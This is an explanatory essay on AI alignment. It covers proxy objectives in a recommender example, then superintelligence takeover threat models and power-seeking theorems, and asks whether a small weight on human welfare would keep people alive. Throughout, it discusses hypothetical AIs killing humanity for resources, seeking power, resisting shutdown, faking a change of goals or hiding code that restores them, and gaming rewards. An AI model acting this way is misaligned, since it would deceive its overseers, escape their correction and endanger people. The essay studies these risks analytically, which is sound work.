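
People then need to know which attributes to include. The model defines an attribute's sensitivity as the human utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, or

(∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i)

In the example, the sensitivity to each attribute equals 1 ÷ (2s_i). At (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and assigns them the same value people do, any sufficiently small efficient move that raises the proxy also raises human utility.

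Ad revenue and engagement were therefore the right proxy at the start. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and beyond that point diversity and well-being matter more. The harm comes from keeping the old proxy for too long. Repeated correction works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

The two remedies together can reach the best state. At each check, people give the system a proxy with the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could trade diversity for revenue to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18, and then trade well-being for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state whenever U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that attributes bring diminishing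 benefits at rising costs.

Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that if they could do so, they would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious problem for community well-being, which designers leave out because they cannot measure it. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse overall. But even an overall decline can be hard to notice, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

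Corrections can also backfire if the system learns from them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made randomly selected users more likely to see videos in which celebrities urged them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

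Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and that it learned to show them more from how they reacted to the campaign. They measured use, not well-being, so the experiment does not establish that the users were worse off. But when the platform tried to correct the system by changing what it showed people, the system apparently used their responses to learn how to keep them watching.

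### A constraint acts as a weight

The designers could instead require well-being to be at least 6, without adding it to the objective. The system would then choose a = e = 5.66, d = 0 and w = 6, for a proxy value of 11.3. If they lowered the requirement slightly, the proxy would rise by 1.06 for each unit of well-being given up. This rate is called the requirement's shadow price.

A system with no such requirement and the objective a + e + 1.06w would choose the same state. The requirement therefore acts like a weight of 1.06 on well-being, even though well-being has no weight in the objective. The table gives the equivalent weight for other requirements.

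| Required well-being | Highest proxy value | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 2.92 |

The two systems behave differently when circumstances change. If the budget doubles to 200, the system with a weight on well-being raises it to 8.49, while the system with the requirement keeps it at 6 and spends the rest on revenue and engagement. The shadow price of the requirement falls to 0.66. If well-being would be above 6 even without the requirement, because it contributes enough to the system's objective, the shadow price is zero.

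The budget also has a shadow price. At (5, 5, 5, 5), one more unit of budget would raise human utility by about 0.1, which is utility's sensitivity to each of the four attributes at that point.

Designers can also place the constraint on the proxy. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes an agent that prioritises its task over avoiding side effects, but may perform below its best on the task by up to a fixed amount, called the slack. With no slack, a second objective of d + w would make no difference to the recommendation system, because only one state maximises the proxy. With a slack of 10 percent, the system could lower the proxy from 14.1 to 12.7 and raise diversity and well-being from 0 to 3.08 each, which would increase human utility from 14.1 to 18.9.

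### When every attribute has a weight

Giving well-being a positive weight does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that if the set of feasible states is bounded, optimizing some such proxy will lower human utility to a given level or below if and only if some state on the frontier has utility that low.

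In the recommendation example, the worst states on the frontier are those like (10, 0, 0, 0), with a human utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can end near one of these states and so do worse than the proxy that omits two attributes, which ended at a utility of 14.1. For instance, maximizing 1,000a + e + d + w leads to almost 10 units of ad revenue and about 0.01 units of each other attribute.

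Smaller errors in the objective reduce human utility much less. With the objective a + e + 0.5d + 0.5w, the system ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), where human utility is 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. Cross and colleagues prove that very bad proxies exist, but note that they don't prove training is likely to produce them.

### Penalties on change

If designers cannot list everything an AI should protect, they might penalise it for changing the world more than necessary. Amodei and colleagues discuss several ways to do this. The simplest is to penalise the distance between the present state and the initial one. A better version penalises the distance between the present state and the one that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing.

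Both penalties put weight on change instead of welfare. The table compares them with an ordinary weight of 1 on well-being, which starts at 5. Each penalty subtracts one unit of utility per unit of distance.

| Event | Weight on well-being | Penalty for distance from the start | Penalty for distance from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system lowers w from 5 to 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| The system raises w from 5 to 7 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
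| An outside event lowers w from 5 to 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| An outside event raises w from 5 to 7 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

All three agents have a reason not to harm the community themselves. The agent in the third column would also resist improvements made by others. The agent in the last column would not, but if an outside event had lowered well-being to 3, its objective would penalize it for bringing well-being back to 5. Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, and that the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests.

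It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The measure of distance matters too, since a spinning fan is either changing constantly or not at all, depending on how we describe it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes a similar point about penalties that compare many variables. If none of the variables reflects community well-being, the penalty may not protect it.

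Other penalties target an agent's influence over its surroundings. One measure, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button cutting power to a million homes counts for only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Penalising influence could also give an agent a reason to break a vase now so that it can't break it later. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises penalties that consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities, since a change that doesn't affect the agent may still matter to someone else.

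## A superintelligence with no concern for people either way

A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, could affect the whole planet the way the recommendation system affected its community. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life. He thinks it would kill everyone, for several independent reasons, though many people expect such an AI to leave us alone because it would have nothing against us.

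One reason is that living things contain matter and energy. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI can use this energy as well as the Sun's far larger supply, so it gains from burning the biosphere whenever that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

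The AI could also kill people as a by-product of something else. If it enclosed the Sun to capture its power, Earth would freeze. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them or defending against whatever they build next.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, ranks these dangers differently in his reply to the essay. He thinks rapid industrialisation is more likely to ruin Earth's climate than enclosing the Sun is to freeze the planet. He also expects people to pose a serious threat only to a fairly weak AI. But if several AIs were fighting each other, a lead of a few days could decide which got most of the resources, so any AI that slowed down for people's sake could lose out. Soares doubts such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to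 gain a decisive advantage.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky write in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI may have to act before it is ready because it does not control when people might build a rival. A group of superintelligences that had agreed to share the available resources would face the same problem, because every newcomer would reduce each member's share.

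### When people help, hinder or make no difference

Let x be the amount of whatever the AI wants, and let its utility be U = f(x), where f rises with x. The amount x depends on the AI's action, a, and on human welfare, w, so x = g(a, w). Welfare affects utility only through x, so its final weight is zero. But if welfare rises slightly while the action stays the same, utility changes at the rate

f′(x) × ∂g/∂w

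where f′(x) is the utility of one more unit of x, and ∂g/∂w is the effect of one more unit of welfare on x. This product is the instrumental value of welfare. Since f′(x) is positive, the sign depends only on whether better-off people raise or lower x. In the table, x is a number of paperclips, a is the number of machines the AI runs, and U = x, so f′(x) is 1.

| Situation | x | Instrumental value of welfare |
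|---|---|---|
| People repair the machines, and do it better when they are healthy | 10a + 3w | +3 |
| People live on an island that the AI neither needs nor fears | 10a | 0 |
| People heat their homes with electricity that the machines could use | 10a − 2w | −2 |

The instrumental value would also be zero if f′(x) were zero, as it might be for an AI that had all it wanted. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this would happen often. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to count them, and then count them again. Each check would add less than the last, but the AI would keep going if it had nothing better to do with the resources.

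A positive instrumental value does not make people safe, because the AI may have a better use for the resources that keep them alive. If the resources that support one unit of welfare could instead run a robot that adds 5 paperclips, the AI gains 2 paperclips by replacing the repairers. Soares argues that once the AI can rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner, it has no reason to keep trading with them. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around, which is a final value.

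In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) predict that an AI will trade only while trade brings it more than taking things by force or other means. Suppose trade brings in 50 units, while seizing people's resources would bring in 400 but use up 370. The AI trades, because 50 is more than 30. If better weapons mean that seizing the resources would use only 300, it yields 100, and the AI stops trading even though its final goal hasn't changed. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a very powerful AI cooperative, since its behaviour could change as soon as its circumstances did.

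### Killing everyone for one more unit

Suppose the AI's utility is the number of units it produces, and it has two plans. One yields 1,000,000 units and harms nobody. The other yields 1,000,001 units and kills everyone. The AI chooses the second plan. The deaths do not enter into the comparison, so the AI would accept any amount of harm for any gain in units, even a thousandth of one.

A positive weight on human welfare would limit the loss of welfare that the AI accepts for a given gain. If U = x + kw, where w is human welfare and k is its weight, the AI accepts a loss of H units of welfare for a gain of G units of x only if G > kH, or equivalently H < G/k. As k shrinks towards zero, G/k grows without limit. When k is exactly zero, the AI accepts any loss of welfare for any gain in x, however small.

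The deadly plan is worth only one unit more than the harmless one, so the AI would choose the harmless plan if the deadly one took two units of extra effort. A small risk of resistance could also change its choice. If there is a probability p that people fight back and leave the AI with nothing, the deadly plan is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,001, which is more than 1,000,000 only if p is below about one in a million.

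But leaving people alone may also be risky. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people build a rival that takes half of the AI's million units. The expected loss is 500 units, so the harmless plan is worth 999,500, and the AI prefers to kill everyone if p is below about one in two thousand. The possible rival gives the AI 500 times as strong a reason to kill people as the extra unit does.

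Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that the AI could use a tiny share of its resources to assign several superintelligent guards to each person, so it wouldn't need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. But a completely indifferent AI would choose whichever method used fewer resources, even if both used almost none.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares generalise the comparison with a model in which the universe is divided into separate regions. The AI's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions, and it is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. The AI needs resources to act, and some actions produce more resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources invested in it and at some point yields extra, as building a solar panel might.

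Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises their three theorems:

- If the AI is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there with resources it isn't using elsewhere.
- If the extra resources would also raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- If the AI does care about the region, but its utility for the region can vary by at most c, it still takes the resources when they add more than c elsewhere.

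Suppose people live in a region of bits containing ten 1s, and another region contains ten 0s. An AI can burn a 1 in either region, which turns it into a useless X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in the other region plus k times the number in the human region. With k = 0, the AI burns all ten of the people's 1s and spends the energy turning the other region's 0s into 1s, which raises its utility from 0 to 10. With k = 0.9, it still burns them, because it loses 9 and gains 10. It leaves them alone only if k is at least 1.

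Thorstad finds the result for indifferent AIs plausible but not very novel. He illustrates it with coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about and which he grinds to powder every morning. He objects to using the model as evidence about AIs in general, because the designers choose k, and if they made it large, the AI would move resources into the human region instead of out of it.

A large k still might not help people much, because it is a weight on bits and not on welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect people's preferences about their own region to be complicated, and an AI that fills the region with as many 1s as possible would probably not satisfy those preferences. They also acknowledge that the model is limited, since real space has no sharp boundaries between regions and the AI itself would be part of the world it acts on.

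### Counting reward functions

The model of regions shows what an indifferent AI would do if it could use more resources. Bostrom's broader instrumental convergence thesis holds that things such as survival, better technology and more resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. If this is true, a paperclip maximiser would not be unusual in pursuing them.

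*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent can shut down forever, or stay on and then choose one of two rooms to remain in. A reward function assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states in some order. Shutting down gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four.

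The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options the first leaves open include a copy of all those the second leaves open, with the states relabelled, then the first tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that if we take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and reassign its values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the first action as favour the second.

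Turner and colleagues define power similarly, as the future reward an agent could expect from a state if it acted optimally, averaged over the reward functions it might have. States that leave more options open have at least as much power under most of the reassigned versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the lower bound on the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters in one example environment. Adding a third room to the example above would have the same effect, since shutting down would then be best in only a quarter of the orders.

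None of this mentions people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorems do not prove it. Turner writes on his website, TurnTrout, that he now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He prefers his later paper with Tadepalli because he thinks it could apply to realistic agents and training.

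Thorstad's best objection to the counting argument uses an environment he calls Dreamland. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter one of five harmless dreams and never leave. There are now seven end states, and if their rewards all differ, a dream is best in five sevenths of the possible rankings. By the same argument, most agents would choose to dream. Replying that the dreams are so alike that a sensible agent would value them equally relies on what agents actually care about, which the counting argument was supposed to do without. If we accept the result instead, offering such dreams would be an easy way to make most of these agents harmless.

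Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a strong objection to claims about AIs in general, but it does not apply to Soares's AI, which has no concern for others to hold it back.

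### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns an independent random value to each complete way the world could be. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. This differs from the result for reward functions partly because Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop calculating to turn humanity into computers.

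Gallow still finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, lead to more choices later, or, in many decisions, preserve her current desires. None of these biases clearly threatens people. A world without people might be less predictable and offer fewer choices, because other agents create decisions for her to make. A bias towards later choices also isn't a bias towards survival. If Sia can either safely end the game or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice after each round she survives, she will probably play at least once.

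He also objects to treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. But he also proves that if Sia has four options, she has at least a 12.5 percent chance of choosing each one, which is alarming if one of them kills everyone.

Gallow's agent, Sia, also differs from Soares's in that she is almost certain to care how people fare. Two worlds that differ only in how people fare get independent random values, and the chance that these values are exactly equal is zero. Sia is as likely to prefer the worse world as the better one. A paperclip maximiser, which is indifferent between many different worlds, would almost never turn up in a random draw of desires. Gallow's results are evidence about agents with unknown desires, but only weak evidence about an agent that we have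 assumed to be indifferent.

That assumption does not guarantee disaster either. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It may give people no weight, but gathering resources or taking anyone's atoms would only delay the delivery. Soares himself says that his conclusion requires that the AI could achieve its goals better with more resources.

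### How much power predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without assuming reinforcement learning. He models agents that maximise expected utility, with utility functions drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another in advance. He defines an agent's power in a situation as the range of lotteries over outcomes it could bring about from there.

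If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries always let the agent shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers, the agent is practically certain to choose the first. Gallow warned that power becomes trivially useful if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative. They imply that agents will accept some sacrifice or risk to gain power, and they help explain why survival and information are useful for so many goals.

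Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all situations and still predict what random agents will choose. An example with four outcomes shows why. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table shows the highest expected utility that each of two agents can achieve in each situation.

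| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gives three outcomes utility 1 and the fourth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Gives one outcome utility 1 and the other three 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome, while the second wants to secure a good one, so they prefer different kinds of power. We cannot say which situation an agent will probably choose without some information about its goals.

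Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, does not have this problem. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better in any other situation, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for AIs in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and requires sacrifices. The thesis therefore applies best to cases like Soares's single dominant superintelligence.

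Power does not always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But if agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. People would not willingly give up the Sun, so an AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy would have a reason to take away their power to stop it.

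### Rewriting the utility function to gain trust

An AI may have an instrumental reason to give people a final weight. The paperclip maximiser that Miller and colleagues describe does so to avoid being turned off. Suppose it could make 1,000,000 paperclips if it kept its goal, but has a 90 percent chance of being turned off first, so it expects to make 100,000. If it gave people half the weight, they would leave it on, and it would make 500,000. The change therefore serves its original goal. Afterwards it would protect people even if it became powerful enough not to need their trust, because it would no longer want only paperclips.

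Miller and colleagues think this will usually happen only if the AI expects to do better as measured by its old utility function, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. If others cannot observe it, the AI does better by pretending to have changed. A pretence with more than a 50 percent chance of success would be worth more than 500,000 paperclips, so the AI would keep its weight of zero. It might also make a real change but hide a program that later restored its old goal. People who suspected this would trust it less, which would reduce its reason to change.

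An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no such reason, since nobody could threaten it. This limits how much reassurance the argument gives about a superintelligence. One possible exception is an AI that expects to meet equally powerful agents from elsewhere in the universe. Miller and colleagues suggest that these agents might judge its goals by how it had treated life on Earth.

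Bargaining can also remove a weight. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally and each adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger AI that gives thumbtacks a positive weight and paperclips a negative one, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now gives paperclips a negative weight, though it approved of each change at the time. A weight on human welfare could disappear in the same way. To prevent this, an AI could refuse any change that would make things worse according to any of its earlier utility functions. But if its earliest one gave people no weight, this rule might make people trust it less.

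### Whether training would produce such an AI

Whether real training produces AIs that give people no weight is a separate question from what such AIs would do. Thorstad (2026) agrees that training often produces goals that differ somewhat from the intended ones. In one case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad points out that many of these examples involve very simple systems and none comes close to an AI that would disempower humanity.

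Thorstad expects AIs trained on a vast range of text to understand much better what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and explained that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would take such an instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about the model's final values, because a paperclip maximiser that understood people well could give the same answer. Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation in his earlier paper, though he thinks that those who expect the motivation to be missing should have to argue for it.

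Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current methods could give a superintelligence any of an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano considers complete indifference less likely, and argues that even a tiny preference for people's survival could save them, because sparing them would require so little of a superintelligence.

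## An AI that gives people a trillionth of the weight

A completely indifferent AI would kill everyone for one extra unit of whatever it wants. Training might instead produce an AI that gives people a tiny but nonzero weight, and the outcome could then be very different.

In his 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would gain a superintelligence between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks even a very slight preference about people, in either direction, would then matter more than the gain. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as helping aliens or honouring gods they don't believe in.

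He thinks an AI that industrialised in a way that kept Earth livable would lose resources mainly through delay, which he guesses would be about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a later start puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the similar-sounding claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun would lose that share of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars, and Arnault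 does not give 77 dollars to everyone who wants it.

Arnault could spend 77 dollars on something he wanted, but Yudkowsky argues that he would do so because he wanted it, and that his having 170 billion dollars would explain very little. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, 77 dollars at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of possible ones. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade for the sunlight, since a superintelligence could probably use it to make whatever they offered in return, and more.

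Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with Christiano's claim that an AI is fairly likely to care a little about people. Yudkowsky says that he is refuting only the argument from size, and that any argument for Earth's survival needs a step in which the AI cares about people. A commenter on another copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, complained that it did not engage with Christiano's argument, which the researcher Carl Shulman had endorsed almost in full.

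In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. Keeping such a pile in your house would take almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't. They think the AI would need to care "at least a little" to preserve humans, and that it probably won't. Both sides therefore agree that zero concern is fatal, but disagree about how likely a little concern is. It is also unclear how much concern would be enough.

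### A share of the Sun and a share of the universe

Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a share of one star's output, while Christiano's billionth to trillionth is a share of everything the AI could ever obtain. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If each has a hundred billion stars, a billionth of the total is four galaxies, and a trillionth is 400 million stars.

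| What the AI gives up | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| The gain from killing people, by Christiano's guess | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | All reachable resources |
| One whole star, for people to keep | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | All reachable resources |

The second row uses Yudkowsky's observation that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it with much less sunlight than Earth now receives. An AI that plans to colonise galaxies would lose very little by giving up one star, and most of its loss from sparing people would come from the delay at the beginning. If an AI's goals concern only the Solar System, the energy people need should be measured as a fraction of the Sun's output, and the AI loses nothing from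 a delay in reaching other galaxies.

### Three utility functions with the same small weight

A weight depends on the units of what it multiplies, as it did for the social planner, so "a trillionth of the weight" means little until we know those units. We also need to know how utility rises with resources. Let e be the weight on people and s the share of resources they get. The rest, 1 − s, goes to the AI's other goals.

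Suppose first that both sides have diminishing returns, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount:

U = (1 − e) log(1 − s) + e log(s)

The AI's utility is highest when giving people slightly more adds exactly as much utility as it takes away elsewhere. If e is the weight on people and s is their share of resources, this means e/s = (1 − e)/(1 − s), so s = e. An AI that gives people a trillionth of the weight therefore gives them a trillionth of its resources. If it owns the reachable universe, people get 400 million stars. If it owns only the Sun's output, they get about 0.2 percent of the light that Earth gets now. Earth would freeze, but people would still have 480 times the energy their bodies use.

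Maximising U is equivalent to maximising (1 − s)¹⁻ᵉ × sᵉ, which is how a standard bargaining model divides resources between two parties with bargaining power 1 − e and e. Christiano seems to think of an AI's motives as a bargain of this kind. He measures kindness by the share of resources an agent would devote to helping weaker agents or, if the agent resembles an economy of many smaller agents, by the fraction of them that are kind.

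Now suppose that both terms are linear:

U = (1 − e)(1 − s) + es

Raising s changes utility at the rate 2e − 1, which is negative whenever e is below a half. The AI therefore gives people nothing, whether e is a trillionth or 0.49. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice lies at the end of the available range. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives the example of someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents, and who, having no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of her money on apples.

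Finally, suppose that people survive only if they get at least a share m, and that the AI cares about their survival but not about anything they get beyond it. Let V be the value of their survival, on a scale where devoting everything to the AI's other ends is worth 1. The AI compares

(1 − e)(1 − m) + eV with 1 − e

and spares people if eV is greater than (1 − e)m. When e is tiny, this is almost the same as eV > m: the weight times the value of survival must exceed the cost. The table gives the weight the AI needs in each case before it will keep people alive.

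| Cost of keeping people alive | Logarithmic | Linear | Survival, V = 1 | Survival, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (Christiano's upper figure) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹² (his lower figure) | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's sunlight) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ (100 watts each) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

With V = 1, a weight of a trillionth is 450 times too small for the AI to leave Earth its sunlight, although it is easily large enough for the AI to give each person 100 watts. With V = 1,000, it is large enough for the sunlight too. The choice depends on e and V only through their product, so to tell whether people survive under an AI that gives them a trillionth of the weight, we also need to know what survival is worth on the same scale.

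A small positive weight can therefore lead to the same outcome as a weight of zero. In the linear case, people get nothing at any weight below a half. In the survival case, the AI's choice changes only when e passes m/V, so a smaller positive weight has the same effect as zero. The logarithmic case is the only one in which every positive weight gets people something, though it may be too little to live on.

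### Concern that does not grow with wealth

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had argued that an extremely small motivation to keep people alive could be enough, because doing so would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. The commenter used the peach example to object, because they thought he had confused "slight caring" with "a slight percentage of resources", when a billionth of the universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion suns.

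Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He contrasted this with a preference worth a fixed amount, which can become negligible next to great wealth. On his definition, slight caring leads almost automatically to human survival, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether an AI would care in that way.

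A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's site imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lower its utility as much as losing 8 million stars, so it would never kill them for the Solar System alone. The reader expects it to accept a slower expansion for their sake as well. But if the delay lost it a trillionth of the reachable universe, or 400 million stars, it would lose 50 times as much utility as it would by killing everyone, so it would kill them once it could reach other stars.

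Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect something like the linear case. If training left an AI with a hundred different desires, most might be easy to satisfy, but at least one would probably be satisfied further by every extra unit of energy. Once the AI had met the others, it would weigh any other use of energy against that desire. The commenter with the peaches likewise thought that dividing resources in fixed shares describes humans and parliaments fairly well, but describes agents trained by reinforcement learning poorly.

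Greenblatt considers it plausible that an AI would care about more than the final arrangement of matter. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This is good evidence that minds with such values are possible, but weaker evidence that AIs would have them, since it comes from a single species.

### People or a substitute for them

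A positive weight on something that resembles human welfare may not protect actual humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't count an optimised imitation built by the AI as human survival. He compares such an AI to people who preserve nature but would also change it to suit their taste, for instance by ending wild animals' suffering.

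Soares and Christiano argued about this at length in 2023. Christiano defined kindness as caring about the preferences of whatever weak agents already exist. Humans have some of it, and he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have a million times less. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He objected that the idea doesn't specify which preferences count or what it takes to satisfy them. An AI that simply granted wishes might ruin everyone except the most careful wishers. It is also unclear how such an AI should treat a baby, whose present preferences don't include growing up.

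Christiano replied that most people who tried to help another species, and found that it hated the help, would try something else. Avoiding an outcome that people consider as bad as death doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive and alter them, though he remained much more sceptical that it would treat them the way they want.

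The survival condition needs a small change to cover substitutes. Suppose the AI values the survival of actual people at 1 and an imitation at 0.99, and that keeping actual people alive takes a billionth of its resources while the imitation takes a trillionth. Choosing the people over the imitation adds 0.01e to its utility but uses almost a billionth more of its resources, so the AI does so only if the weight e is above about one in ten million. This threshold is a hundred times higher than it would be if the only alternative were extinction.

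Substitutes could be much closer to the originals than this. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds, might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources. He later added that moving everyone into shelters might delay the AI about as little as scanning their brains, in which case uploading would save it hardly anything. Nesov suggests that a superintelligence unwilling to use even that much could kill everyone now alive and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives, so that humanity would still have a future.

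If e is slightly negative, eV in the survival condition is negative too, so the AI kills people even if sparing them would not set back its other goals. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but possible, because people are so prominent in training data that an AI could pick up odd desires about them. He estimates an 8 percent chance that such desires lead to many deaths and a 4 percent chance that they lead to extinction.

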